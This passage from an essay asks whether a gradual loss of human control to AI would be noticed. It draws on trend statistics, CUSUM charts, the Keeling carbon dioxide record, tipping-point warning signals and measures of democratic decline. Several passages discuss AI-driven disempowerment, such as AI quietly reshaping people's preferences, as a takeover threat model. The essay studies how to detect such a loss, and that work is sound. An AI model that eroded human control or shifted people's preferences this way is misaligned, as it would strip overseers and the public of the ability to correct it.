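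Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", arguing that pressure in one system weakens resistance in the others. This argument concerns coordination more than noticing. For example, if voters wanted the state to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying against such protection, and each success would give them more to spend next time.

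There are already signs of such divided interests. Axios reports that a third of American wealth depends on shares linked to expectations about AI. A saver who worries about AI may therefore lose money if the government slows it down. This gives savers a reason to hesitate before supporting restrictions, though it doesn't prove that they will oppose them.

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by acting in a way that leaves both worse off. Suppose two companies each score 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company then gains a point by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and score 2 instead of 3, even though they may both understand the dilemma.

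If inspectors can detect racing and impose a 2-point penalty, racing scores 2 instead of 4 against a slower rival and 0 against another racer. Each company then does better by slowing down, which is why the tools in the employees' statement matter. Nolan reports that the companies want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

Citizens can correctly identify a problem with a public AI system, report it to the right office and still fail to get it corrected. US agencies often invite comments at hearings and workshops, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* cites research finding that participants lack enforceable authority. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that institutions routinely respond to challenges by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible, which often slows or blocks change.

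*Memetic Capture* argues that people could in principle recognise a loss of economic or political influence, but that cultural influence is different because culture shapes what people want. If AI slowly changed people's preferences, they would experience the new preferences as their own and feel no loss. This may be true of some changes, but half of the Americans in Kennedy and colleagues' survey expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Many people, then, still judge AI by standards that it hasn't changed.

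### Observations that would favour each side

Jedlička's view would gain support if the public learned more about low-profile uses of AI, such as welfare assessments, as those uses spread. It would gain more support if protests led to lasting reversals, for example if a benefits office returned decisions to caseworkers and had not automated them again five years later. Lasting differences between countries in how much they delegate to AI would also support it.

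The claim that people would not notice a loss of control would be stronger if many people remained worried about AI in general but few could name a decision that had moved to it. Stronger evidence still would be fewer objections in the offices that had used AI longest, even though their records showed that staff were less and less able to overrule it. If people could name the changes and objected to them, but the changes went ahead anyway, that would instead support Kulveit and colleagues' reply about coordination.

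An absence of protest would not show whether people are losing control. Jedlička allows for years of quiet before protest erupts, and *Memetic Capture* predicts that people may never feel a loss. The quiet could also mean that people have lost nothing. To tell these possibilities apart, someone needs to record who makes which decisions and who can reverse them, separately from how people feel about it.

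## Can statistics reveal a trend that people miss?

A record of who makes which decisions is useful only if someone can tell a trend in it from ordinary ups and downs. Statistics can do this even when the change is far too slow for people to notice, as long as the data exist and the analyst compares them with a fixed starting point. The main drawback is that detecting a slow trend takes a long time.

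### How long a trend stays hidden

In the rented house with the leaking pipe, the leak wastes one more litre a day each week. Suppose the household's other water use varies at random from week to week, with a standard deviation of 10 litres a day, so that about two weeks in three fall within 10 litres a day of the average. Suppose also that this noise is independent, meaning a high week doesn't make the next week any more likely to be high.

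Let b be the trend per period and σ the standard deviation of the noise. An analyst with n readings can fit the straight line that lies closest to them. The slope of the line is an estimate of b, and its standard error is the typical size of the mistake that noise causes:

standard error = σ / √(sum of squared distances of the reading times from their midpoint)

For n evenly spaced readings, the sum is n(n² − 1)/12, or about n³/12, so the standard error is about 3.46σ/n^(3/2). By a common rule, a slope counts as real if it is more than twice its standard error, which happens by chance about one time in 20 when there is no trend. Setting b equal to twice the standard error gives:

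n ≈ (6.9σ/b)^(2/3)

At that point the analyst has only an even chance of finding the trend, because noise is as likely to push the fitted slope below the limit as above it. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998), a study of environmental measurements, uses a stricter condition, a 90 per cent chance of detection, which requires a slope of 3.3 standard errors. The table shows how long the analyst must wait under each condition.

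| Trend per period | Wait for an even chance | Total change by then | Wait for a 90% chance | Total change by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 17 periods | 1.7σ | 24 periods | 2.4σ |
| 0.01σ | 78 periods | 0.8σ | 109 periods | 1.1σ |

The original leak matches the first row. The tenant has an even chance of finding it after 17 weeks, when it loses 17 litres a day. A leak that grows a tenth as fast takes 78 weeks to find, but by then it loses only about 8 litres a day. The tenant can find the slower leak after a smaller total change because a longer record has more readings to average out the noise and gives the trend more time to widen the gap between the first and last readings.

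But the slower leak wastes about 2,160 litres before anyone finds it, compared with 1,070 for the faster one. So whether a slower trend is less harmful depends on whether the harm comes from the level a process has reached or adds up over time. The harm adds up when, for example, a benefits office wrongly rejects a few more people each year.

### A baseline that moves

People often judge the present by the recent past, as the Twitter users did with the weather. Suppose the tenant compares each week's reading with the average of the five weeks before it. Those five weeks are on average three weeks in the past, so in week t the expected gap is:

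bt − b(t − 3) = 3b

The week number cancels out, so the expected gap stays the same as the leak grows. For the slower leak, the expected gap is 0.3 litres a day (0.03σ), while the noise in the comparison is about 11 litres. After ten years this leak wastes 52 litres a day, but the tenant's expected gap is still 0.3 litres.

If the tenant kept the average of the first five weeks as a fixed baseline, the expected gap would be almost 10 litres by week 100 and almost 52 litres after ten years. A fitted line would probably have revealed the leak in the second year. The tenant misses the leak because their baseline rises with it, but someone who has the readings and uses them all can detect it even though it is slow.

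A fast enough trend would show up even against a moving baseline. If water use rose by σ every week, the gap would be 3σ and the tenant would soon notice. The tenant misses the slower leak because they judge each small gap separately and then forget it. If they kept all the weekly gaps and added them up, most of the noise would cancel out, and after about 145 weeks the expected total would be twice its standard deviation.

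### Adding up small deviations

A fitted line suits a single check at the end, but refitting it every week and stopping at the first suspicious slope creates many chances for a false alarm. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for continuous checking, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of deviations from a fixed baseline.

To use it, the analyst first converts each reading into z, its distance above the baseline in standard deviations. The running total S then changes according to this rule:

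new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The chart gives an alarm when S passes a threshold, h. The allowance k is usually half the size of the jump the analyst wants to catch. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that without the allowance, the total would wander further and further from zero even if nothing had changed. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long run of low readings from masking a later rise.

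*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with simulated readings from a process that should average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. The example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Reading | Value | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
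| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The high fourth reading raises the total, but the next two readings bring it back almost to zero. From the eighth reading on, every reading adds to the total, which passes 5 at the twelfth. No reading is as much as three standard deviations from 50, so a chart that applied that common limit to each reading separately would have given no alarm.

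The chart is less good at showing when a change began. Bourazas estimates the start as the reading after the last zero. In this run, that is reading 2, which is six readings too early.

With a lower threshold, a change can be detected sooner, but there are more false alarms. The table shows this for a chart designed to detect upward jumps of one standard deviation. The thresholds come from Bourazas's slides, as does the approximation used to calculate the delays.

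| Threshold h | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 50 | 5 |
| 3.5 | 200 | 7 |
| 5.1 | 1,000 | 10 |

For a single indicator, making false alarms 20 times rarer is worthwhile because it only doubles the delay in detecting a real change. Keeping false alarms rare across many indicators is harder. A chart that detects changes in both directions, with k at 0.5 and h at 5, gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings. A ministry that ran 100 such charts on independent weekly figures would get a false alarm about every five weeks, and its staff might well stop investigating alarms.

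The textbook chapter compares this two-sided CUSUM chart with a simpler one that judges each reading separately. For a jump of half a standard deviation, the average delay is 38 readings with the CUSUM chart and 155 with the simpler one. For a jump of one standard deviation, the delays are 10 and 44 readings. The simpler chart is faster only for very large jumps. It is slower for smaller ones because it ignores earlier readings, much as NASA did when it treated severe damage to a seal as a freak event.

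Page's chart suits sudden, lasting jumps better than slow trends. A slow trend eventually triggers it, but while the readings still average less than k above the baseline, the total keeps falling back to zero. A smaller k helps but requires a higher threshold to keep false alarms rare. The baseline must also stay fixed. If an office resets it every January to the previous year's average, the chart has the same weakness as the tenant's five-week comparison.

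### When high readings come in runs

Both methods assume independent noise, but real noise is often correlated from one reading to the next. If guests stay for a month, the household uses more water for four weeks in a row, and those four readings look like the start of a trend.

Weatherhead and colleagues worked out how much longer an analyst must wait for a 90 per cent chance of detection when the noise is correlated. They used monthly readings and wrote φ for the correlation between one month's noise and the next. With b as the trend per year, the wait in years is about:

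n ≈ [(3.3σ/b) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

In one example, the trend is 5 per cent a decade and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Detecting the trend takes 16.3 years if the noise is independent, 23.4 years if it has a correlation of 0.5, and 33.3 years if the correlation is 0.8.

Ignoring the correlation can also make an analyst see trends that don't exist. At a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error of the slope is about 1.73 times the one calculated for independent noise. An analyst who used the smaller figure would find a "significant" trend in trendless data about one time in four instead of one in 20. According to Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 also cuts the CUSUM chart's average time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to model how each reading depends on the one before and chart only the model's prediction errors.

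People planning to monitor something seldom know how strongly the noise will be correlated over time. For ozone measurements at Tateno, in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a trend of 0.3 per cent a year would take about 14 years. If the correlation were estimated from only two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years, and five years of data would narrow it to about 11 to 17. The noise in figures from offices and opinion polls is probably correlated too, since the same staff, budgets and news stories last for months. Detection times calculated by assuming independent noise are therefore likely to be too short.

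### The carbon dioxide record

The time needed to detect a trend also depends heavily on what people measure. Weatherhead and colleagues expected ultraviolet light at Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, to increase by 0.6 per cent a decade, and estimated that detecting this would take 97 years. But Charles David Keeling, who ran the carbon dioxide measurements there, showed within a year or two that carbon dioxide was increasing, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*.

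Scientists had suspected since the 19th century that burning coal and oil might add carbon dioxide to the air, but the chemical methods for measuring it gave erratic results. In the 1950s Keeling developed a more accurate instrument and found almost the same concentration, about 310 parts per million (ppm), wherever he sampled air far from cities and forests. Most of the variation other scientists had reported was therefore measurement error, and without that error even a small trend could be detected.

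Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa began in 1958. Sundquist and Ralph Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, recount that the first year was stressful because the readings drifted unexpectedly and power cuts stopped the measurements for weeks at a time. The drift turned out to be a seasonal cycle caused by northern plants taking up the gas in summer and releasing it in winter. The upward trend was easier to see in Antarctica, where Charles Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, reported a "small but persistent increase".

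Keeling (1976) reports that the yearly average carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa rose by 3.4 per cent between 1959 and 1971, but that the rise slowed in the mid-1960s before speeding up again. Someone who had only a few years of readings from that decade might have thought the rise was ending.

Over the longer run, the carbon dioxide level clearly rose. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, gives yearly averages of 316 ppm for 1959 and 377 ppm for 2004, a rise of 61 ppm. But at the average rate over that period, each year's level would have been only about 4 ppm above the average of the previous five years.

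Keeling worked hard to keep the measurements comparable. His technicians checked the instrument against bottles of reference gas, those bottles against more reliable ones, and some of the more reliable ones against his most accurate instrument. Sundquist and Keeling report that these checks revealed a drift of just 0.06 ppm in the reference gases between 1959 and 1974.

He still made a much larger mistake by using reference gases that contained carbon dioxide in nitrogen instead of air, which made all the readings 2.5 to 4 ppm too low. The error hardly affected earlier conclusions, because nearly all of them depended on differences between readings and the error ran through the whole record. If it had started partway through, it could have hidden several years of the rise. Carbon dioxide was increasing by only 0.8 ppm a year in the 1960s, according to dpa-AFX's *Record CO2 Levels To Impact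 World For Centuries* (2026).

Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, had preferred large surveys about once a decade. Scripps argues that such a sparse record would have let people question whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation.

Budget cuts interrupted Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements in 1964, and they would probably have stopped for good if he had not fought for them. Later, one funder required two discoveries a year. Keeling argued that the measurements were important enough to justify two programmes at the same place, and NOAA has run its own there since 1974. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a US budget proposal for 2027 would cut the observatory's funding.

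The record established that carbon dioxide was rising, but a trend alone doesn't show its cause. Linking the rise to fossil fuels required other evidence, including figures for how much fuel people burned. Scripps Institution of Oceanography notes that the curve fits the assumption that 57 per cent of fossil-fuel emissions stay in the air, even where the rise speeds up. Similarly, a CUSUM chart could show that a benefits office overrules its software less often than before, but not whether the software has improved or the staff have stopped checking it.

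### What the method needs

Statistics can reveal a trend only if somebody knows what to measure. Carbon dioxide is a single substance that mixes through the whole atmosphere, so readings from one remote mountain can represent the world. Nobody has an equally clear measure of human control. Even with a clear measure, the steadiest indicator is not always the best one, because detection depends on the size of the likely change relative to the noise. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a 5 per cent rise per decade in ultraviolet light would take 16 years to detect in Tucson and 20 in Detroit, where the readings vary more. But they expected a larger rise in Detroit, and the rises they expected would take 30 years to detect in Tucson and 26 in Detroit.

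Measurement also has to start early, because an analyst who starts late can find the trend from then on but can't see what has already happened. When Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide, it was already more than 30 ppm above its pre-industrial level. Scientists know this because they later measured air trapped in polar ice. An office that hands decisions to software leaves no comparable record unless someone keeps the files.

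The measurement must stay the same, or the analyst must know exactly how it changed. In Albuquerque, a simple fitted line showed ultraviolet light falling by 0.85 per cent a year, four times the standard error. But the readings seem to have dropped abruptly by about 9 per cent in September 1986, for reasons nobody had established. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for the drop, the trend disappeared. If an instrument changes halfway through a record and nobody knows by how much the readings shifted, detecting a trend takes about half as long again. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while can avoid much of this delay. Similarly, a survey that rewords a question could spend a year asking a random half of its sample the old version and the other half the new one.

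Finally, there has to be enough time left to respond before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose the harm becomes irreversible once a process has moved 1.5σ from its starting point. A trend of 0.1σ per period reaches that limit in 15 periods, before the analyst has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. A trend of 0.01σ takes 150 periods, which leaves about 40 to act even if the analyst waits for a 90 per cent chance of detection. With a fixed limit like this, a slower trend therefore leaves more time to respond. These figures assume that the limit is known and the trend stays steady, but both assumptions may fail in a system that tips suddenly.

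A slower trend is harder to detect before a fixed deadline. Suppose the last staff who can do the work without software will retire in 60 periods. The slower trend reaches an even chance of detection only after 78 periods, so the evidence would probably come too late. Four times as many independent readings per period would halve the noise and cut the wait to about 50 periods. The manager could get them by pooling figures from four similar offices, though this would help less if the same events, such as a change in the law, affected all four at once.

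## Do systems give warning before an abrupt change?

Some systems change little under years of slow pressure, then shift quickly to a very different state from which they don't easily return. The threshold they cross is called a tipping point. Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which AI harms accumulate and end in a collapse of this kind, but leaves open what the early warning signals would be. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signals in how a system recovers from small disturbances.

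### Why a slow push can end in a sudden drop

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a review of the theory and the early evidence, use the example of a harvested population, such as the fish in a bay. If X is the size of the population, it changes at this rate:

rate of change = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

The first part is natural growth, which stops when the population reaches 10, the most the bay can feed. The second part is the catch, and c is the fishing pressure. While fish are plentiful, the catch hardly falls as the population shrinks, so the boats take a growing share of the remaining fish. The table shows what the equation implies as fishing pressure slowly rises.

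| Fishing pressure c | Population settles at | Collapses if pushed below | Recovery rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | no such level | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| 2.61 | 0.4 | already collapsed | – |

Raising the pressure from 2 to 2.5 lowers the population by 1.5, but raising it from 2.6 to 2.61 lowers it by 4.6. Someone who plotted only the population would see a steady decline, with no sign that the next small increase in pressure would cause a sharp drop. In other systems, the average moves even less before an abrupt change.

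Undoing the last small increase in fishing pressure doesn't bring the fish back. A collapsed population stays collapsed until the pressure falls below about 1.8, because the boats take such a large share of the few fish that remain.

The last two columns show two changes that come before the collapse. The population gets closer to the level from which it can't recover, so at a pressure of 2.6, a disease that killed a tenth of the fish would make it collapse. The population also takes longer to recover from small losses. This is known as critical slowing down, the term Scheffer and colleagues use.

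### What slowing down does to the readings

The recovery rate λ is the rate at which a small deviation from the usual level shrinks. After time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of the deviation is left. The deviation halves in about 0.7 time units when λ is 1, and in about 7 when λ is 0.1.

Researchers can seldom disturb an ocean and time its recovery, but weather and other random shocks disturb it constantly. If y is the deviation, then over a short time:

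change in y = −λy × time + random shock

Suppose the shocks add σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time. Recovery shrinks every deviation at the rate λ, and therefore shrinks its square at the rate 2λ. The variance V settles at the value where the two effects balance:

σ² = 2λV, so V = σ²/(2λ)

The variance is therefore proportional to 1/λ. One time unit after a reading, a fraction e^(−λ) of its deviation is left, and the rest of the new reading comes from new shocks that are independent of the old reading. So the correlation between readings one time unit apart is e^(−λ).

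If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The average deviation is zero in both cases, so methods for detecting a trend in the average, such as fitting a line, would miss the change.

How much the variance increases depends on how the shocks arrive. Scheffer and colleagues use a version with one shock per period, in which the same fall in λ multiplies the variance by only about 4.8, because each reading comes right after a new shock that hasn't had time to fade. The correlations are the same in both versions.

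Variance alone can also mislead, because it depends on the strength of the shocks as well as the speed of recovery. If the shocks become twice as strong, the variance quadruples even though the system recovers as fast as before. The correlation doesn't depend on how strong the shocks are, so it is worth checking both. But the correlation will also rise if successive shocks become more alike, for example because the weather has become more persistent.

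### An experiment on a whole lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested the theory by deliberately changing a lake's food web. At the start, small fish that eat zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) dominated the lake, and there were only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,280 young ones.

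The researchers expected the bass to eat the small fish or scare them into the shallows. Larger zooplankton would then spread and graze on the algae, whose numbers would swing up and down until the lake settled into a new state. For comparison, they monitored but did not alter a nearby lake where bass already dominated. Both lakes had the same weather, so a hot summer that upset the algae should have affected both.

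Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The researchers calculated the warning signals from daily readings over the previous 28 days. Around July 2009, the recovery rate in the lake with added bass fell close to zero, and the correlation between one day's reading and the next came close to one. The variance in that lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times much higher than in the other lake. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll.

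The signals therefore appeared more than a year before the transition was complete, but after the food web had begun to reorganise. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have restored the old food web, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning came in time to be useful.

The researchers had also made detection as easy as they could by changing the lake slowly, taking very frequent readings and using a comparison lake. Stephen Carpenter acknowledges in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

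Ordinary monitoring gives much poorer results. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes around the world. Treating plant and animal plankton separately gave 18 cases, and only four looked like the kind of tipping the theory describes. Other abrupt changes seemed to have different causes, such as a sudden change in the lake's conditions.

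The best group of methods, which combined the records of several kinds of plankton, correctly classified 59 per cent of the monthly records and 71 per cent of the yearly ones as heading for a tipping point or not. The uncertainty in both figures was too large to show that either was better than chance. The older approach, which follows one kind of plankton at a time through a moving window, was right about only 29 per cent of the yearly records.

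O'Brien and colleagues also tested a machine-learning model. One version recognised 92 per cent of the monthly records that led to a tipping point, but it also gave false alarms for 80 per cent of the others. If 100 out of 1,000 lakes were approaching a tipping point, it would give 92 correct alarms and 720 false ones, so about one alarm in nine would be right. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have hardly tested it on real data.

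### Collapses that come without the signal

A large shock can tip a system that isn't losing stability. In the fishing example, a disease that killed 40 per cent of the fish at a pressure of 2.5 would take the population from 5.8 to 3.5, which is too low to recover. The fishing pressure would not have changed, so the earlier readings would have shown no slowing down.

Conditions can also change too fast for the signal to develop. If the fishing fleet doubled in a single season, the population could collapse before anyone had enough readings to estimate a variance. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* reports simulations of population collapse in which how quickly conditions changed could significantly affect how detectable most of the signals were.

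A fast change can tip a system that would have survived the same change made slowly. In the same way, a waiter carrying a full tray may drop it by running across a floor that he could safely walk across. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, explains that this can happen when a system falls too far behind its changing surroundings. Warning signals are least reliable in this case, because the mathematics behind them depends on the system keeping up.

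People may also be measuring the wrong thing. A system with several connected parts has several recovery rates, and a collapse can come after only one of them has slowed. If people measure a quantity that hardly reflects this slowdown, the readings will look normal. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual signals can be absent even in fairly simple ecological models. Knowing what to measure requires detailed knowledge of how the system collapses. Boerlijst and colleagues note that researchers often gain this knowledge only afterwards.

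Early warning signals can also be false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show these signals despite having no tipping point.

Even a correct signal may come late. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment* describes an experiment in which the size of an animal population became more variable only about one generation before the collapse. The animals' behaviour changed about twice as long before the collapse, and their bodies also changed before the statistics did. People who know a system well may therefore get an earlier warning from a direct sign of trouble than from a general-purpose statistic.

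### The trouble with studying only collapses

Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, in which the correlation between readings rose before every one. But the analysts had picked those periods because an abrupt change followed, so the result doesn't show how often the correlation rises without one. Histories of accidents have the same weakness.

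The share of collapses that follow a signal is different from the share of signals that come before a collapse, and people who need a warning want to know the second. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare confusing the two with an error in a criminal case that reached California's Supreme Court in 1968. A mathematics instructor had testified that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was less than one in 12 million. The court overturned the conviction because even a rare description may fit several people in a large population.

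Boettiger and Hastings then showed that studying only populations that collapsed can produce an apparent warning signal. They simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that nothing was pushing any population towards a tipping point. Some still collapsed by chance. In the 266 collapses they examined, variance and correlation trended upward just beforehand more often than in the simulations as a whole.

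This happens because a stable population usually bounces back after a loss. To collapse by chance, it has to suffer many losses in quick succession, and a run of losses shows up in the data as high correlation and variance. An analyst who studied only the 266 collapses would conclude that the method worked.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations does not show that the warnings were right. When the signal appeared, they point out, each population still tended strongly to return to its usual size, and most populations in that position would have recovered. A manager who acted on every such signal would mostly be reacting to chance.

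Fitting a complete model of an approaching tipping point reduced the problem and gave no false signals in the 266 cases. But Boettiger and Hastings warn that this method can still be affected. They recommend repeated experiments, in which researchers can count the systems that didn't collapse as well as those that did.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

Researchers cannot run repeated experiments on the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt makes the water heavier, which helps it sink. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, less water sinks, and the circulation weakens further. This feedback could produce a tipping point. Melting ice and extra rain might push the system towards it by diluting the salt.

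*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used the theory to predict when the circulation would collapse. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the researchers used sea-surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020 as an indicator. They found that variance and correlation both rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there. They then fitted a model in which the system moves steadily towards a tipping point, and extended it into the future. One method predicted a collapse in 2057 and another in 2065.

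The range around that date has changed more than once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2034 to 2128. The journal's first version gave 2025 to 2095, according to Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*. *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), an archive of updated code, reports that the researchers found two coding errors. The corrected article gives 2037 to 2109.

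A choice about the data matters more than these corrections. Sea temperatures also rise because the whole planet is warming, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average warming to isolate the effect of the circulation. Subtracting it only once moves the estimated date 58 years, from 2065 to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288. They prefer subtracting it twice because that best matches more direct estimates of the circulation, but the date isn't firm when it depends this much on one adjustment.

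The method is also useful only for a limited period. In the fitted model, 50 years of data reliably show the rise in variance only after the system is more than halfway to the tipping point. Once about 15 per cent of the way is left, a random shock will, on average, tip the system in less than 50 years, before it reaches that point.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues objected in 2024 that the uncertainties were too large to predict when such a system would tip. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to the 2023 forecast in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. The Ditlevsens partly agree. They accept that their interval holds only if the model is roughly correct, and that the true uncertainty is larger if other mechanisms are at work. They also can't rule out a partial collapse.

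According to Lohmann, a partial collapse would be a problem for the forecast. In a simple model that divides the northern Atlantic into two regions, sinking can stop in one and continue in the other. A signal of slowing down would then show that some threshold was near, but not whether all or only part of the circulation would stop. Lohmann adds that researchers can't check the method against past cases, because no one has observed a collapse caused by human emissions.

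Researchers disagree about whether the circulation is losing stability at all, as well as about predicting the date. The newer evidence on stability is mixed.

In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse warming or extreme amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. This is strong evidence against a complete shutdown in those models, but a much weaker circulation could still do a lot of harm.

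The models may also be too stable. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in observations and climate models. But the models matched the observed signal only at warming levels above the Paris Agreement's goal. The paper concludes that the real circulation could reach a tipping point much earlier than the models suggest. The mismatch could instead mean that the observations exaggerate the loss of stability, an explanation the paper considers but rejects.

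Other researchers have looked for physical signs instead of statistical ones. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in a complex climate model and found that the usual statistical signals depended on the period they analysed. They propose monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They conclude from reconstructions of the present ocean that the circulation is heading towards tipping.

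van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, report another possible sign. In their ocean simulation, part of the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real current moved gradually north at the same place between 1993 and 2024. That fits a weakening circulation, but the jump itself has happened only in a simulation.

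The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, has become less sure that the circulation will survive this century. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, the circulation did not collapse abruptly before 2100 in any of the newest models in the panel's latest assessment, but the panel no longer expressed "high confidence" that it would not.

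The evidence is therefore a reason to worry about the circulation's stability, but it doesn't give a reliable date for a collapse. A longer record would help, but it might not come soon enough. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found that the signals in a climate model gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

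### Markets and offices

The social evidence that Scheffer and colleagues review comes from financial markets, and it is mixed. Prices have become more volatile before some major events and unusually calm before others. Stocks tend to move together more in a falling market, which may be a warning sign. But people, unlike the fish that ecologists study, often react to a forecast. Traders who discover a reliable pattern make money from it until it disappears.

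None of that evidence concerns people's control over decisions, where the method would be hard to apply. It requires many comparable readings and a system that keeps returning to a usual level. A company that replaces its software every year may never settle for long enough. It is also unclear whether control has a tipping point, since an office might lose it at a steady pace.

The simplest test is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery, as Scheffer and colleagues suggest. It doesn't need a long record, and it is safe if the disturbance is small. A benefits office could switch off its software for one morning each year and record how long the staff took to clear the backlog. If that took two days in the first year and nine in the fifth, the manager would have to check whether the office had lost staff or taken on more cases. If it had done neither, the drill would show that the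 office was finding it harder to cope without the software. The manager could not conclude that a tipping point was near, but the result would be worth knowing even if no sudden collapse followed.

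## Can human control over decisions be measured?

Control over decisions has no unit, so people can track it only through indicators. Political scientists have faced a similar problem for decades in trying to measure how far citizens control their governments. They have yearly records for almost every country, yet they disagree about whether democracy has recently declined around the world.

### The dispute over democratic decline

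The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) and the American organisation Freedom House rate countries every year, relying heavily on expert judgement. Their average ratings rose steeply in the 1990s and fell modestly in the 2010s. V-Dem's 2023 report, which weighted countries by population, found that the average person's level of democracy had fallen back to where it was in 1986. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites V-Dem data showing that in 2024, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 were becoming more democratic.

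Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in objective indicators. They call an indicator objective if several qualified experts with the same information would give the same answer. The winner's share of the vote is objective in this sense, unlike a judgement about whether the election was "free and fair".

They found little sign of a global decline in democracy. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats has, if anything, shrunk. An index of whether opposition parties can compete rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 out of 1 during the 1990s and then held steady. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend over the years. The number of journalists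 in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

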